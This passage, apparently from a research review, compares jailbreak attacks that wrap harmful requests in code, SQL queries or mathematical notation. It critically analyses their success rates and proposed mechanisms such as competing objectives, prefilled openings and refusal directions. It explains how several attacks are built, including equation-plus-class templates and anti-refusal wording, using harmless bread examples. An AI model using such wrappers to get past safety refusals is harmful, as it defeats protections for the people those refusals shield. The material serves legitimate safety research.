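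The headline figure depends on the retries. The first try succeeded 75.5% of the time, below CodeChameleon's 85% on the same models. The second raised the total to 88.2%, and the other three added the rest. Still, requests took only 1.51 tries on average, so retrying would add little work for an attacker with an automated helper.

The choice of helper model mattered mainly for the most resistant target, Claude Sonnet 4, where the success rate was 90% with DeepSeek-R1, 82% with Grok-3 and 78% with DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over five target models, the success rates with the three helpers were between 93% and 97%. The programming language mattered even less. On Llama 3.3 70B, classes in Python, Julia, Go and Java all had success rates of 96% or 98%, a difference of one request in 50.

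### How much the code does without the instruction

Liang and colleagues attribute their results to a "safety generalization lag", which is mismatched generalization applied to code. One of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

They kept the generated code and changed the English instruction that accompanied it, with GPT-4o as the target:

| Instruction sent with the code | Success rate |
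|---|---|
| Full instruction | 90% |
| Same instruction, reworded | 72% |
| Wording against refusals removed | 32% |
| Only a short request to complete the code | 40% |
| No instruction | 36% |

The last three versions all lack the wording that discourages refusals, and their numbers of successful requests differ by at most four. The two versions that keep it succeed at least 72% of the time. The rest of the instruction therefore seems to contribute almost nothing on GPT-4o. The researchers also credit the instruction with putting the model in a code-completion mode, but code with no instruction did about as well as code with an instruction that lacked only the wording against refusals.

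CodeChameleon's prompt contained similar rules, but their effect there is unknown. Here the rules make a difference of more than 50 points, so competing objectives seem to matter as well as mismatched generalization.

Code still has an effect of its own. With no instruction, GPT-4o completed 36% of the stubs with content that the judge model found harmful. The experiment didn't pair the wording against refusals with a plain request, so it can't show whether that wording would have worked without the code. The effect of each may well depend on the other. The experiment also covers only one of the eight models, on which the attack was comparatively weak, so the instruction might matter less for the models that reached 100%.

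### Tests on other models

Two broader comparisons give context for these attacks, although neither includes all three. Fang and colleagues tested their 30 rebuilt jailbreaks on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. They classed QueryAttack and two other attacks as "formal wrappers", which package a request in a structured format such as code or a specification. A separate class contained attacks that scramble or mask the request and have the model recover it.

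On GPT-5.1, the formal wrappers averaged 65.2% and the scrambling attacks 26.0%. If this holds more widely, hiding the words has become the less promising approach against at least some newer models. But on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the formal wrappers averaged only 2.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which these attacks can exploit, while a model meant for research can treat such requests more cautiously. They did not test this explanation.

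GPT-OSS-120B may also resist fewer kinds of code wrapper than the 2.1% figure suggests. BreakFun succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B, the smaller model in the same family, although none of CodeAttack's three encodings exceeded 9% on it. The larger model may behave differently, and these comparisons don't include BreakFun's rate on it.

The more recent comparison is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight systems. A category named "Wrappers and Schemas" was among the most effective, along with role-play and template attacks. Across all systems and eleven attacks, however, the share of unsafe responses rose only from 11% to 19%.

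Results in the benchmark varied widely between systems. Under attack, the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer got worse by about 21 points on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers than they did to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list possible reasons for this improvement, including real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten prompts and errors by the judges. They deliberately withhold the prompts and the exact set of attacks, so their result supports the effectiveness of wrappers in general but doesn't confirm that any of the three designs here works.

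### How visible the request remains

A person who reads the three kinds of prompt would have quite different chances of noticing the request.

| Attack | What happens to the request | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| BreakFun | Stays whole, in plain words | Fields of an imagined object |
| QueryAttack | Splits into three readable phrases | Ordinary prose |
| CodeMimicry | Becomes the description of a function | Body of the completed code |

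Of these attacks, BreakFun hides the request the least. The request appears in plain English as text inside the program, where anyone who read the whole prompt would find it. The surrounding question might mislead a reader because it is about the program's output. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas emphasize that BreakFun, unlike earlier attacks, has no input encoding and no reconstruction step.

QueryAttack breaks a request into the parts of a query but leaves its most revealing word unchanged. Someone who had never seen SQL could probably guess that a query containing "baking method" and "bread" is about how to bake bread. The query needs no decoding, though its harmless category and missing verb make it look more like a library search than a request for help.

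CodeMimicry changes the request the most. The helper model replaces the original sentence with the kind of professional description found in real software. Each line can look reasonable, so a reader would have to think about what the finished function would contain. The description is still in English, however, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on such text and is much less successful when comments are filtered out.

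There is no sign that better-hidden requests succeed more often. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model tested in both the BreakFun and QueryAttack papers. BreakFun, which leaves the request in full view, had a success rate of 89% on it. QueryAttack's rate was 66% with its best single language and 89% with a free choice of languages. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different requests and judging rules, but Claude 2's results with CodeAttack's readable string showed the same pattern.

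## Requests restated as mathematics

CodeMimicry uses a helper model to turn a request into a description of unfinished software. Two years earlier, an attack called MathPrompt used a model to restate requests as mathematics. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions as exercises about sets, operations and logical conditions, then gave the exercises to other models to solve.

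### Bread in mathematical notation

A set is a collection, so set theory can name the things or actions in a request and sort them into kinds. Abstract algebra studies operations that combine two elements into one, and "do this, then that" is such an operation. Logic adds predicates, which are statements about an unspecified x that become true or false once someone says what x is. Predicates can express the conditions that an action has to meet. For the bread request, the result might look like this:

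```
A = actions possible in a kitchen;   x ∘ y = do x, then y
D(x): "x makes dough";   L(y): "y turns dough into a loaf"
Show that ∃ x, y ∈ A with D(x) ∧ L(y), and let g = x ∘ y
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∈ means "in" and ∧ means "and". The last line is therefore a request to prove that the actions possible in the kitchen include one that makes dough and one that turns dough into a loaf. Doing the first and then the second is g, which amounts to baking bread.

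A mathematician could answer this without knowing how to bake, because the proof only has to pick an x and a y that fit the definitions, and it can stay as abstract as the question. An abstract proof would be useless to someone who wanted a recipe, so MathPrompt also includes an instruction to illustrate the solution with a real-world example. To illustrate g, the model has to give possible values for x and y, such as kneading flour and water and then putting the dough in a hot oven. The recipe appears in this example, and the proof before it is mostly a formality.

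The mathematics is also less rigorous than it looks. MathPrompt's published examples describe the actions as a group, a structure in which every element has an inverse that undoes it, but an action like baking can't be undone. In the paper's example of a successful attack, GPT-4o didn't object to this and assumed one of the conditions it was supposed to prove. The specific content came in the illustration, a short and fairly generic detective story. The target model evidently needs to understand the notation, but it doesn't need to be good at proofs.

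The mathematical rewriting removes the sentence that asked for instructions, but it leaves the subject in readable English. The bread example contains the words "makes dough", and the definitions in the published examples are just as readable.

### MathPrompt's results

Bethany and colleagues used 120 harmful questions from an earlier jailbreak study, most of them from public collections. They gave GPT-4o two worked examples and had it convert each question into a mathematics problem. HarmBench's classifier labeled the answers, and its labels matched human judgments on 87 of a sample of 100.

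The attack succeeded 73.6% of the time on average, with rates from 65.8% to 87.5%. The same questions in plain words got harmful answers about 1% of the time.

The paper's 13 models are really 11, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each appear twice, once with Google's default safety settings and once with the adjustable filters turned off. Counting each model once, with its default settings, gives almost the same average, 73.5%. The filters had little effect. Turning them off led to one more success out of 120 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and nine more on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

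The contrast between 1% and 73.6% is less informative about the cause, because the two conditions differ both in the form of the question and in whether the prompt asks for a real-world example. Bethany and colleagues didn't try the plain question with that instruction, or the mathematics without it. They support their explanation with an analysis of embeddings (numerical representations of text), but that can't separate the two factors either.

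### Six encodings compared

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (May 2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, asked whether mathematical notation is enough to get a request past refusal, or whether the request has to become a real mathematical problem. They call turning a request into such a problem "deep reformulation". In their experiments, a helper model (GPT-4.1-mini) reformulated requests as set theory (following MathPrompt), formal logic and quantum mechanics.

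They compared these with three encodings that a short script can apply without understanding the request:

- The addition equation cuts the sentence into six pieces, gives each a letter and asks for the sum. A shorter version for bread would define A as "how to", B as "bake" and C as "bread", and ask for A + B + C.
- Conditional probability uses the same pieces but asks for the probability of the last one given the others.
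- Symbol injection scatters mathematical symbols through the sentence, as in "how ∇ to bake ∑ bread".

The requests were 159 from HarmBench and the 100 from JailbreakBench, and GPT-5-nano was the judge model. These are the average success rates:

| Encoding | Models tested | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 8 | 51% | 63% |
| Formal logic | 8 | 50% | 61% |
| Quantum mechanics | 8 | 38% | 44% |
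| Addition equation | 4 | 15% | 11% |
| Symbol injection | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Conditional probability | 4 | 7% | 5% |
| No wrapper | 8 | 10% | 7% |

Deep reformulation had an average attack success rate of 46% on HarmBench and 56% on JailbreakBench, compared with 11% and 9% for rule-based encodings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these encodings work no better than a plain request.

That claim is slightly too strong for the addition equation. On the four models that received it, plain requests succeeded 8% of the time on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench, so the equation roughly doubled the rate. It raised the rate on three of the models but lowered it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 11% to 1% on HarmBench and from 6% to zero on JailbreakBench. The obvious disguise may itself have made that model more likely to refuse.

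The addition equation is essentially the payload splitting attack from 2023 with plus signs between the pieces. Its much lower success rates suggest that models have become better at recognizing a sentence that has been split up.

Prompts using conditional probability succeeded about half as often as those using addition, although both contained the same pieces. A sum suggests combining the pieces, but a model can answer a question about probability without considering what they mean. Some models may therefore have answered the probability question instead of the underlying request. The results can't confirm this because the judge only labelled answers as harmful or not, which grouped misunderstandings with refusals.

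Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on four models with every prompt pasted twice into the same message. The average change was less than half a percentage point, and 48 of 56 comparisons moved by 5 points or less. They take this as evidence that the attacks are robust. Repeating a text is a very mild test of robustness, but it gives a sense of how much the scores vary for incidental reasons. The largest change was 13 points, well below the gap of at least 35 points between the two families.

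### Sets, proofs and quantum states

The formal logic encoding turns the request into a theorem that the target model has to prove. It defines predicates for the things and actions involved and states some premises. For a request about baking bread, a premise could be that any dough put in a hot oven becomes a loaf, and the model would have to prove that a loaf exists. As with set theory, the model also has to give a real-world example.

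Set theory and formal logic scored within 3 points of each other on both test sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that logic may work better on newer models because it spreads the intent over a chain of deductions. But the advantage they found for logic on OpenAI's GPT-5 models came mostly from GPT-5-mini, and on GPT-5 itself set theory did better on one of the test sets.

A later paper from the same group, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), found that the most effective notation depends on the model, as with CodeAttack's data structures. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic succeeded 44% of the time and set theory 25%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, set theory succeeded 58% of the time and logic 41%.

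The quantum version treats situations as states of a physical system and actions as processes that change one state into another. In the usual notation, with U as the unknown process, the bread problem would be:

```
Find U such that |⟨loaf|U|flour⟩|² ≈ 1
```

The expression on the left is the probability of finding a loaf after applying U to flour, so the task is to find a process that almost certainly produces bread.

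The quantum encoding had lower average rates than the other two, by at least 12 points on HarmBench and 17 on JailbreakBench. Zhang and colleagues suggest comprehension failure as one of two reasons, which fits the results for Vicuna 13B. That model's rates were 21% and 15% with the quantum encoding, close to its rates for plain requests, but 45% and 59% with set theory. GPT-5 also gave far fewer harmful answers to the quantum version than to set theory, though a weak grasp of physics is a less likely explanation for that model.

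They also suggest that the labels on the quantum states are too revealing, as "loaf" and "flour" would be here. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the set theory and logic problems also define their symbols in plain English. The paper shows one request, for an article that blames South Korea alone for the Korean War, in all the encodings. The logic version spells out each predicate as a descriptive phrase. The quantum version names the two countries but labels their states only as passive or active, so in this case it reveals less than the logic version.

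A third possibility, which is only a conjecture, is that quantum problems lead to less useful real-world examples. The model might illustrate a quantum process with an example from physics, rather than with the kind of procedure it would give for a sequence of actions. This would lower the success rate even if the model neither refused nor misunderstood.

### Does deep reformulation explain the gap?

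In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues call the depth of the reformulation "the decisive factor". They are more careful in their discussion, where they acknowledge that the two families of prompts also differ in length, complexity and formatting.

The gap widens when the comparison is limited to the four models that received all six encodings, so the unequal number of models does not explain it. On those four, deep reformulation averaged 56% on HarmBench and 64% on JailbreakBench.

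The difference in instructions is a more serious problem. The target model had to solve a problem and illustrate the solution with deep reformulation, but with the rule-based encodings it had to decode a message and answer it in detail, which made explicit that the prompt contained a hidden message. The researchers didn't swap the instructions, so the difference could account for some of the gap.

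An earlier attack, LogiBreak, provides part of the missing test. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, used GPT-3.5 to translate requests into short logical formulas, a year before Zhang and colleagues presented formal logic as a new encoding. "How to bake bread" might become:

```
∃x (Bread(x) ∧ Bake(x))
```

The prompt surrounds the formula with a sentence that suggests an academic setting and an instruction to provide practical steps. The researchers also tested the same prompt with the plain request in place of the formula. With five tries per request on five models, the plain version succeeded 0% to 8% of the time and the formula version 70% to 85%, according to a Llama judge model. A stricter GPT judge gave lower rates for the formulas, but the best were still far above those for plain requests.

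The instruction alone can't explain LogiBreak's result, and the form of the request makes a very large difference. It is reasonable to expect something similar for MathPrompt and the 2026 encodings, though their instructions are worded differently.

LogiBreak suggests that the reformulation may not have to be deep. Its formulas are one line long, pose no problem to solve, and keep the main words of the request as predicate names. Symbol injection also keeps the words, but it hardly works. One difference is that symbol injection leaves a complete sentence that asks for something, whereas the formula only states that some x is bread and gets baked. The formula has no "how" in it, so the accompanying instruction has to add the question back. Perhaps the request mainly needs to stop looking like a request, and a full mathematical problem is one way to achieve that.

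If so, restating encoded requests in plain words should help a filter. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that does this before screening the requests.

The helper model may also add information to a request as well as disguising it, whereas the rule-based encodings add none. The original bread request doesn't mention dough, but the version in set notation does, because whoever wrote it had to break baking into two stages. MathPrompt's examples similarly split a goal into separate actions and conditions. The target model therefore receives a request that is already partly worked out, which could make its answers more specific and so more likely to count as harmful.

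The comparison of six encodings lacks its most important control, in which the helper model would rewrite each request just as thoroughly in ordinary prose, so it can't show whether the jailbreak needs mathematics. Two other results bear on this question, but neither is a proper substitute for that control.

Peng and colleagues compared LogiBreak with an older method that puts a request in the past tense, so that it reads like a question about history. On HarmBench requests, the past-tense version succeeded about 66% of the time on two of three models and 5% on the third. On JailbreakBench requests, its success rate never exceeded 7% with either judge model. LogiBreak did better in every comparison.

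For *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) wrote 400 prompts that present dangerous aims as engineering design tasks in ordinary technical English. Three small open models fully complied with 94% of them, as graded by GPT-4o. That is higher than any average for the mathematical encodings, but the figures aren't comparable because the prompts were new and had no plain versions to serve as a baseline. Some also resemble legitimate engineering work, such as designing a security drone, and a model might have answered plain versions of those too.

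These results make it plausible that mathematics is only one of several effective ways to rewrite a request. A better test would have the same helper model rewrite each request twice, once as mathematics and once as prose of similar length, with the same instruction attached to both versions.

### An equation with the steps missing

EquaCode combines mathematics with code, and it doesn't disguise the request at all. It comes from the researchers who later developed CodeMimicry. Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *EquaCode*, write each request as an equation in words, with a person, some tools and an unknown x on one side and the request itself on the other. For bread:

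```
baker + oven + x = bake bread
```

Here, x must be the steps a baker with an oven takes to bake bread. The meaning is easy to see, even though this isn't strictly an equation because its terms are not quantities that can be added or subtracted.

The second half of the prompt is a Python class with a field for each part of the equation. The steps start as an empty list, and the model has to complete the function that fills it. The same template works for every request, so the attack needs only one try and no helper model.

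The attack succeeded on an average of 79% of the 520 AdvBench requests across six models, ranging from 18% on Llama 3.1 405B to 98% on GPT-4 Turbo. On four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, the success rate was at least 96%. GPT-4 judged the answers from the main six models, and only answers with the maximum score of 10 counted as successes.

Liang and colleagues then tested the equation and the class separately, using 50 of the requests. As a baseline, they asked the models in ordinary language to break each request into steps.

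| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 76% | 2% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Equation only | 74% | 42% | 74% | 30% | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Class only | 96% | 66% | 98% | 54% | 26% | 54% | 66% |
| Equation and class | 100% | 94% | 98% | 88% | 74% | 70% | 87% |

The class is more effective than the equation on every model, and combining them is at least as effective as using either alone. GPT-3.5 is the only model on which the equation did not help. Liang and colleagues found that the model tended to rearrange the terms instead of working out the steps, another case of comprehension failure.

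On average, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of its parts, although they describe it as greater. Compared with ordinary language, the equation alone adds 27 points and the class alone adds 48, or about 75 in total, while the combination adds 70. Some models were already close to 100% with the class alone, which left little room for a larger effect. The claim clearly holds for GPT-4o mini, where separate rates of 16% and 26% rose to 74% in combination. It fails for Llama 3.1 70B, where the separate gains add up to 86 points but the combination reached only 70%.

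The template also contains pressure unrelated to equations or classes. It describes the person as having no morals and requires concrete operations instead of general analysis. No version of the experiment removed only this wording. Wording against refusals made a large difference in CodeMimicry, so this pressure could matter a good deal too.

### Why a readable equation can succeed

EquaCode leaves the request readable on one side of the equation, and the equation alone averaged a 45% success rate. That is much higher than the 2026 comparison would suggest, since mathematical formatting around readable words had little effect there.

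Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models. The only model both studies tested was GPT-4o mini, where EquaCode's equation succeeded 16% of the time and the addition equation had success rates of 30% and 22%. The studies used different requests and judges, but neither readable equation was very effective on this model. Most of EquaCode's high average for the equation comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

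The combination is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because it reached 74% on GPT-4o mini without any deep reformulation. It differs from the addition equation in using code and in what the model has to solve for. The model solves the addition equation by joining the pieces into a sentence, which it can then refuse to answer. In EquaCode the unknown is the set of steps, so the model can't solve the equation without answering the request.

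The same distinction fits the deep encodings, in which the model can't illustrate its solution without giving details. It also fits BreakFun and CodeMimicry. On this view, a mathematical wrapper works more by making the answer part of the task than by hiding the request, so it would be a case of competing objectives more than mismatched generalization.

Demanding practical steps can't be the whole explanation, since LogiBreak's plain-request control also demanded them and almost always failed. The form of the request seems to matter too, but the studies so far have usually changed both at once. Adding an unknown for the steps to an addition equation would be a simple way to separate the two effects, but neither study did this.

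## Why refusal fails to trigger

Most attacks so far change both how a request looks and what the model has to produce, so success rates alone can't show why refusal fails. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A wrapped request may be too different from the requests the model was trained to refuse. Training on code may have made the model's tendency to complete programs stronger than its tendency to refuse. The model may not detect the purpose of a request before it starts to answer. Or the structure of the code may draw the model's attention away from the harmful words.

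The first explanation, that these prompts are far from the refusal training, is also called mismatched generalization. The second, that the model has a habit of completing what it is given, is a case of competing objectives. The other two describe what might go wrong inside the model, and either could be true alongside the first two.

### Distance from the refusal training

If distance matters, a less familiar programming language should weaken refusal. Ren and colleagues tested this by translating CodeAttack from Python into C++, which is also common in public collections of code, and Go, which is much rarer. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and the string encoding, which leaves each request readable.

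| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude Instant | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

The paper emphasizes that the success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when Go replaced Python, and concludes that refusal carries over less well to less popular languages. The GPT-4 results fit this conclusion, but something other than rarity must explain most of the increase on Claude 2, because C++ alone raised the rate to 72% and Go added only one more successful request. One possibility is that the translated prompts contained more program text, since C++ and Go usually need more declarations than Python.

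CodeMimicry's success rates on Llama 3.3 70B were nearly equal in Python, Julia, Go and Java, but all were so close to 100% that they could not have differed much. The average number of tries per request is more informative. Liang and colleagues report 1.18 for Python, 1.44 for Julia, and 1.58 for both Go and Java. The most familiar language was therefore the easiest to attack with, which is the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. However, the differences are small, and the helper model may just write better prompts in Python.

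Both tests also measure distance indirectly, by how rare a language is in public code. A language that is rare there isn't necessarily rare in a company's refusal training data, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

Bethany and colleagues tried to measure distance using the text itself. They computed an embedding for each plain request and its MathPrompt version and compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.27, and a plot showed the plain and mathematical prompts in separate groups. They concluded that the encoding fundamentally changes how the attacked model represents a request.

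The measurement can't support that conclusion, because the embeddings came from a separate model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, not from any of the models under attack. The researchers also didn't test harmless requests rewritten as mathematics, which would probably be far from their originals too, or check whether prompts with lower similarity succeeded more often. The figure of 0.27 confirms that a mathematics problem differs from a plain question, but it doesn't explain why a model answers one and refuses the other.

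### The habit of completing code

Ren and colleagues suspected that training on code teaches models to prioritize completing a program over avoiding harm. If so, making a prompt look more like ordinary training code should strengthen the attack. To test this, they placed a harmless quick sort routine before the queue-encoded CodeAttack prompt. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. When they placed the same routine before a plain request, both models still gave no harmful answers.

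With 50 requests, these increases amount to five more successes on GPT-4 and nine more on Claude 2. The GPT-4 difference could easily be due to chance. The plain-text control shows that, at least on these two models, nearby code isn't enough and the request has to be part of the program. But the sorting routine also made the prompt longer and less like ordinary language, so the distance explanation predicts the same increase. Padding the prompt with an equal amount of harmless prose would have helped separate the two explanations.

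*SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, varied the wording and format of requests separately. It used 104 requests for malicious software, each written in four versions. Two versions were in ordinary language, and two were laid out as engineering specifications, with configuration fields, named functions and implementation rules. In each format, one version kept the words that made the danger explicit and the other removed them. Unlike most wrapped requests, these ask for a harmful program, but the comparison still shows how much a request's form affects refusal. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

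| Version | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, explicit words | 100% | 96% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary language, words removed | 66% | 50% | 41% | 38% | 55% |
| Specification, explicit words | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Specification, words removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Removing the explicit words lowered refusal by a third or more, but the specification format nearly eliminated it even when those words remained. The format therefore mattered more than hiding suspicious vocabulary. A model that doesn't refuse doesn't always give a useful answer. In the last row, 53 of Mistral's 104 replies were degenerate text.

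Chen and colleagues then looked for a change inside the models that might accompany the loss of refusal. They gave each model harmless programming tasks, some that produce code (implementing or copying a function) and some that produce prose (explaining or reviewing one). For each kind of task, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The difference between the two averages gave a "code-output" direction. In all five models, turning a harmful request into a specification moved its activations along this direction, towards code output.

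The researchers also checked what the direction responds to. On harmless tasks written as prose, asking for code alone instead of code with an explanation moved the activations by 0.17 to 0.49 on their scale. Replacing the prose with a multi-line layout moved them by at most 0.025. The direction evidently responds much more to what the model has to produce than to how the prompt looks, which fits the completion habit explanation better than the distance explanation.

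Chen and colleagues say they have not established that the shift towards code output causes the drop in refusal. The two are correlated, but the specifications also changed the length of the prompt and the role given to the model.

Causal evidence comes from a simpler format, in which the question stays in plain words. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with and without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open questions and Qwen3 8B refused them much less often, but both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. The instruction to reply with a letter caused the drop in refusals, whether it appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt.

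Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of a refusing first word rose gradually from about layer 11 when the question was open-ended. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusing word did not rise. The researchers disabled the ten attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a refusing word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

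The recovery was small, and even weaker in Qwen3. A single letter reveals far less than a set of instructions, so a model may have less reason to withhold it. Still, the experiment shows that a demand for a particular kind of output can compete with refusal even when nothing in the question is disguised. Jailbreaks that ask a model to fill in an empty list or finish a function create a similar demand.

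In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same competition in an attack that uses ordinary prose. They moved a short phrase that prompts the model to continue from inside the user's message to just after it, which made harmful answers much more common. They identified a few attention heads that supported these answers and a few that supported refusal. On Llama 2 7B, multiplying the output of three "continuation" heads by five raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 64%, while doing the same to three "safety" heads instead lowered it to 4%.

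The researchers labeled the heads by whether disabling them lowered or raised the success rate, which partly determines these results. Unsurprisingly, strengthening the heads had the opposite effect. The more substantial finding is that so few heads can change the rate this much. The study didn't involve code, so it is evidence of a general tendency to continue text, but it can't show that training on programs created or strengthened that tendency.

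### Recognising intent before answering

Lv and colleagues based CodeChameleon on the hypothesis that a safety-trained model first checks whether a request has a harmful purpose, a step they call intent security recognition, and then generates a response that fits the result. An attack would therefore have to get past the check but leave the request clear enough for the model to answer. CodeChameleon scrambles the words to get past the check and includes code for unscrambling them so that the model can still understand the request.

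To test the hypothesis, Lv and colleagues gave three sizes of Llama 2 unscrambled requests, supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, and let the models continue. The models gave harmful answers in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the prompt. The researchers reasoned that supplying the opening is equivalent to forcing a model past the first stage, and that the high rates show how readily it helps once it is past the check.

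The result can also be explained without two stages. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) attributes many jailbreaks to safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a reply. If a model learned to refuse by starting with a refusal, replacing its opening words removes most of the effect of that training. In the Llama 2 test, the request was written plainly, so the models may have recognised its purpose and complied anyway.

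*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested that possibility on other small models. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With a supplied opening, refusals by Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 100% to 3%. The prompts it now answered averaged 0.975 out of 1 on the probe's harm score, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. Three other small models showed the same pattern.

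As Kwon points out, part of this is true by design, because the model processes the request before the opening words, so they can't change the earlier activations. The experiment's new finding is that the signal of harm was strong to begin with and didn't prevent compliance. A supplied opening can therefore prevent refusal even when the model recognizes the harm, and Lv and colleagues' test can't show that recognition fails.

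Kwon also repeated part of the experiment on a base model with no safety training. When he blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the supplied opening, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. An equally large block elsewhere left the share at 64%. Since this model had no refusal to suppress, the opening must work largely through the ordinary tendency to continue a text. The supplied-opening test is therefore better evidence for a completion habit than for a separate check on intent, although this habit applies to any text, not only code.

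Other work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *HARC* (2026) compared a direction in the activations associated with harmfulness with another associated with refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverged most in the late layers. The paper hypothesises that this divergence allows certain jailbreaks, which may or may not include code wrappers, to weaken refusal while the signal of harm remains.

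A defence against QueryAttack provides better evidence for the recognition explanation. Zou and colleagues told models to identify the parts of the query, describe it in natural language, and only then respond. Harmful answers became much rarer on three of the four models. The models could evidently work out what the query was for, and doing so before answering restored much of their refusal. Yet CodeChameleon also has the model write out the hidden request first, and that attack usually succeeded. Its prompt includes rules against refusing, which may be why the recovered request doesn't trigger a refusal.

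### Attention drawn to structure

Zou and colleagues offer a more specific account of QueryAttack, in which the query's structure has the influence that harmful words normally would. They used contrastive input erasure, which estimates how much each part of a prompt affects the choice between two possible next words, in this case "Sure" for compliance and "Sorry" for refusal.

When the request was in plain words, the phrase naming the dangerous act pushed the model strongly towards "Sorry". When the request was written as an SQL query, the word "method" and the SQL keywords before the final condition had most of the influence, which pushed the model towards "Sure". In the bread example, the model would similarly respond to the form of a query for a baking method and give little weight to the word "bread".

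The paper illustrates this with one request, which is too little to establish a general pattern. The researchers describe the results as attention scores, but the method measures how much words influence the output, which is different from the attention weights in the model's heads. Even if the pattern held for every request, it would mostly restate what needs explaining, because a model that accepts a request must have given less weight to whatever would have made it refuse.

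Researchers have studied attention more thoroughly in attacks that add an optimized string of text, often meaningless to a reader, to the end of a plain request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) measured four models' attention to the harmful request while an algorithm improved the string. Attention fell considerably in all four models, and the median for Gemma 2 9B went from about 0.8 to 0.3.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), researchers copied the outputs of the attention layers from successful attacks into failed ones, at the positions just before the reply. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so attention can be part of the cause of a jailbreak. But the algorithm that builds these suffixes searches directly for text that makes the model comply, and a program written to look normal might work quite differently. QueryAttack has had no comparable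 test.

### CodeMimicry's effect on activations

Liang and colleagues' analysis of CodeMimicry is the most detailed study of how a code wrapper affects a model's internal activations. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and collected 50 prompts that succeeded and 50 that the model refused. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 50 unfinished programs based on harmless instructions. They then recorded every layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply.

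In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the refused prompts, successful prompts and harmless code overlapped in the earlier layers. From about layer 16, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful prompts stayed close to the harmless code.

To put a number on this, they defined a refusal direction at each layer. Let μ be the average activation of a group of prompts:

```
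r = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖
score(group) = μ_group · r
```

The double bars give the length of the difference, so dividing by it gives an arrow of length 1 pointing from harmless code towards refused prompts. The score is how far a group's average lies along that arrow. Refused prompts had positive scores that increased in later layers, and harmless code had negative scores. The scores of successful jailbreak prompts followed those of harmless code across the layers.

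Some of this separation is built into the definition. Subtracting the two scores gives

```
score(refused) − score(harmless) = ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖
```

which is positive for any two groups with different averages. Two sets of recipes would separate in the same way. An example with only two numbers per activation makes this clearer. If refused prompts average (5, 1) and harmless code averages (1, 1), the direction is (1, 0) and the scores are 5 and 1, a gap that was certain to appear.

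The average of the successful prompts played no part in the definition, so their position is informative. They did not land near the refused prompts, even though both groups carry harmful requests. But the researchers sorted the prompts by outcome, and the activations come from just before the reply. At that point, prompts about to be refused should look different from prompts about to receive code, whatever the cause. The helper model also writes new code for each attempt, so the refused prompts may have described their aims more openly.

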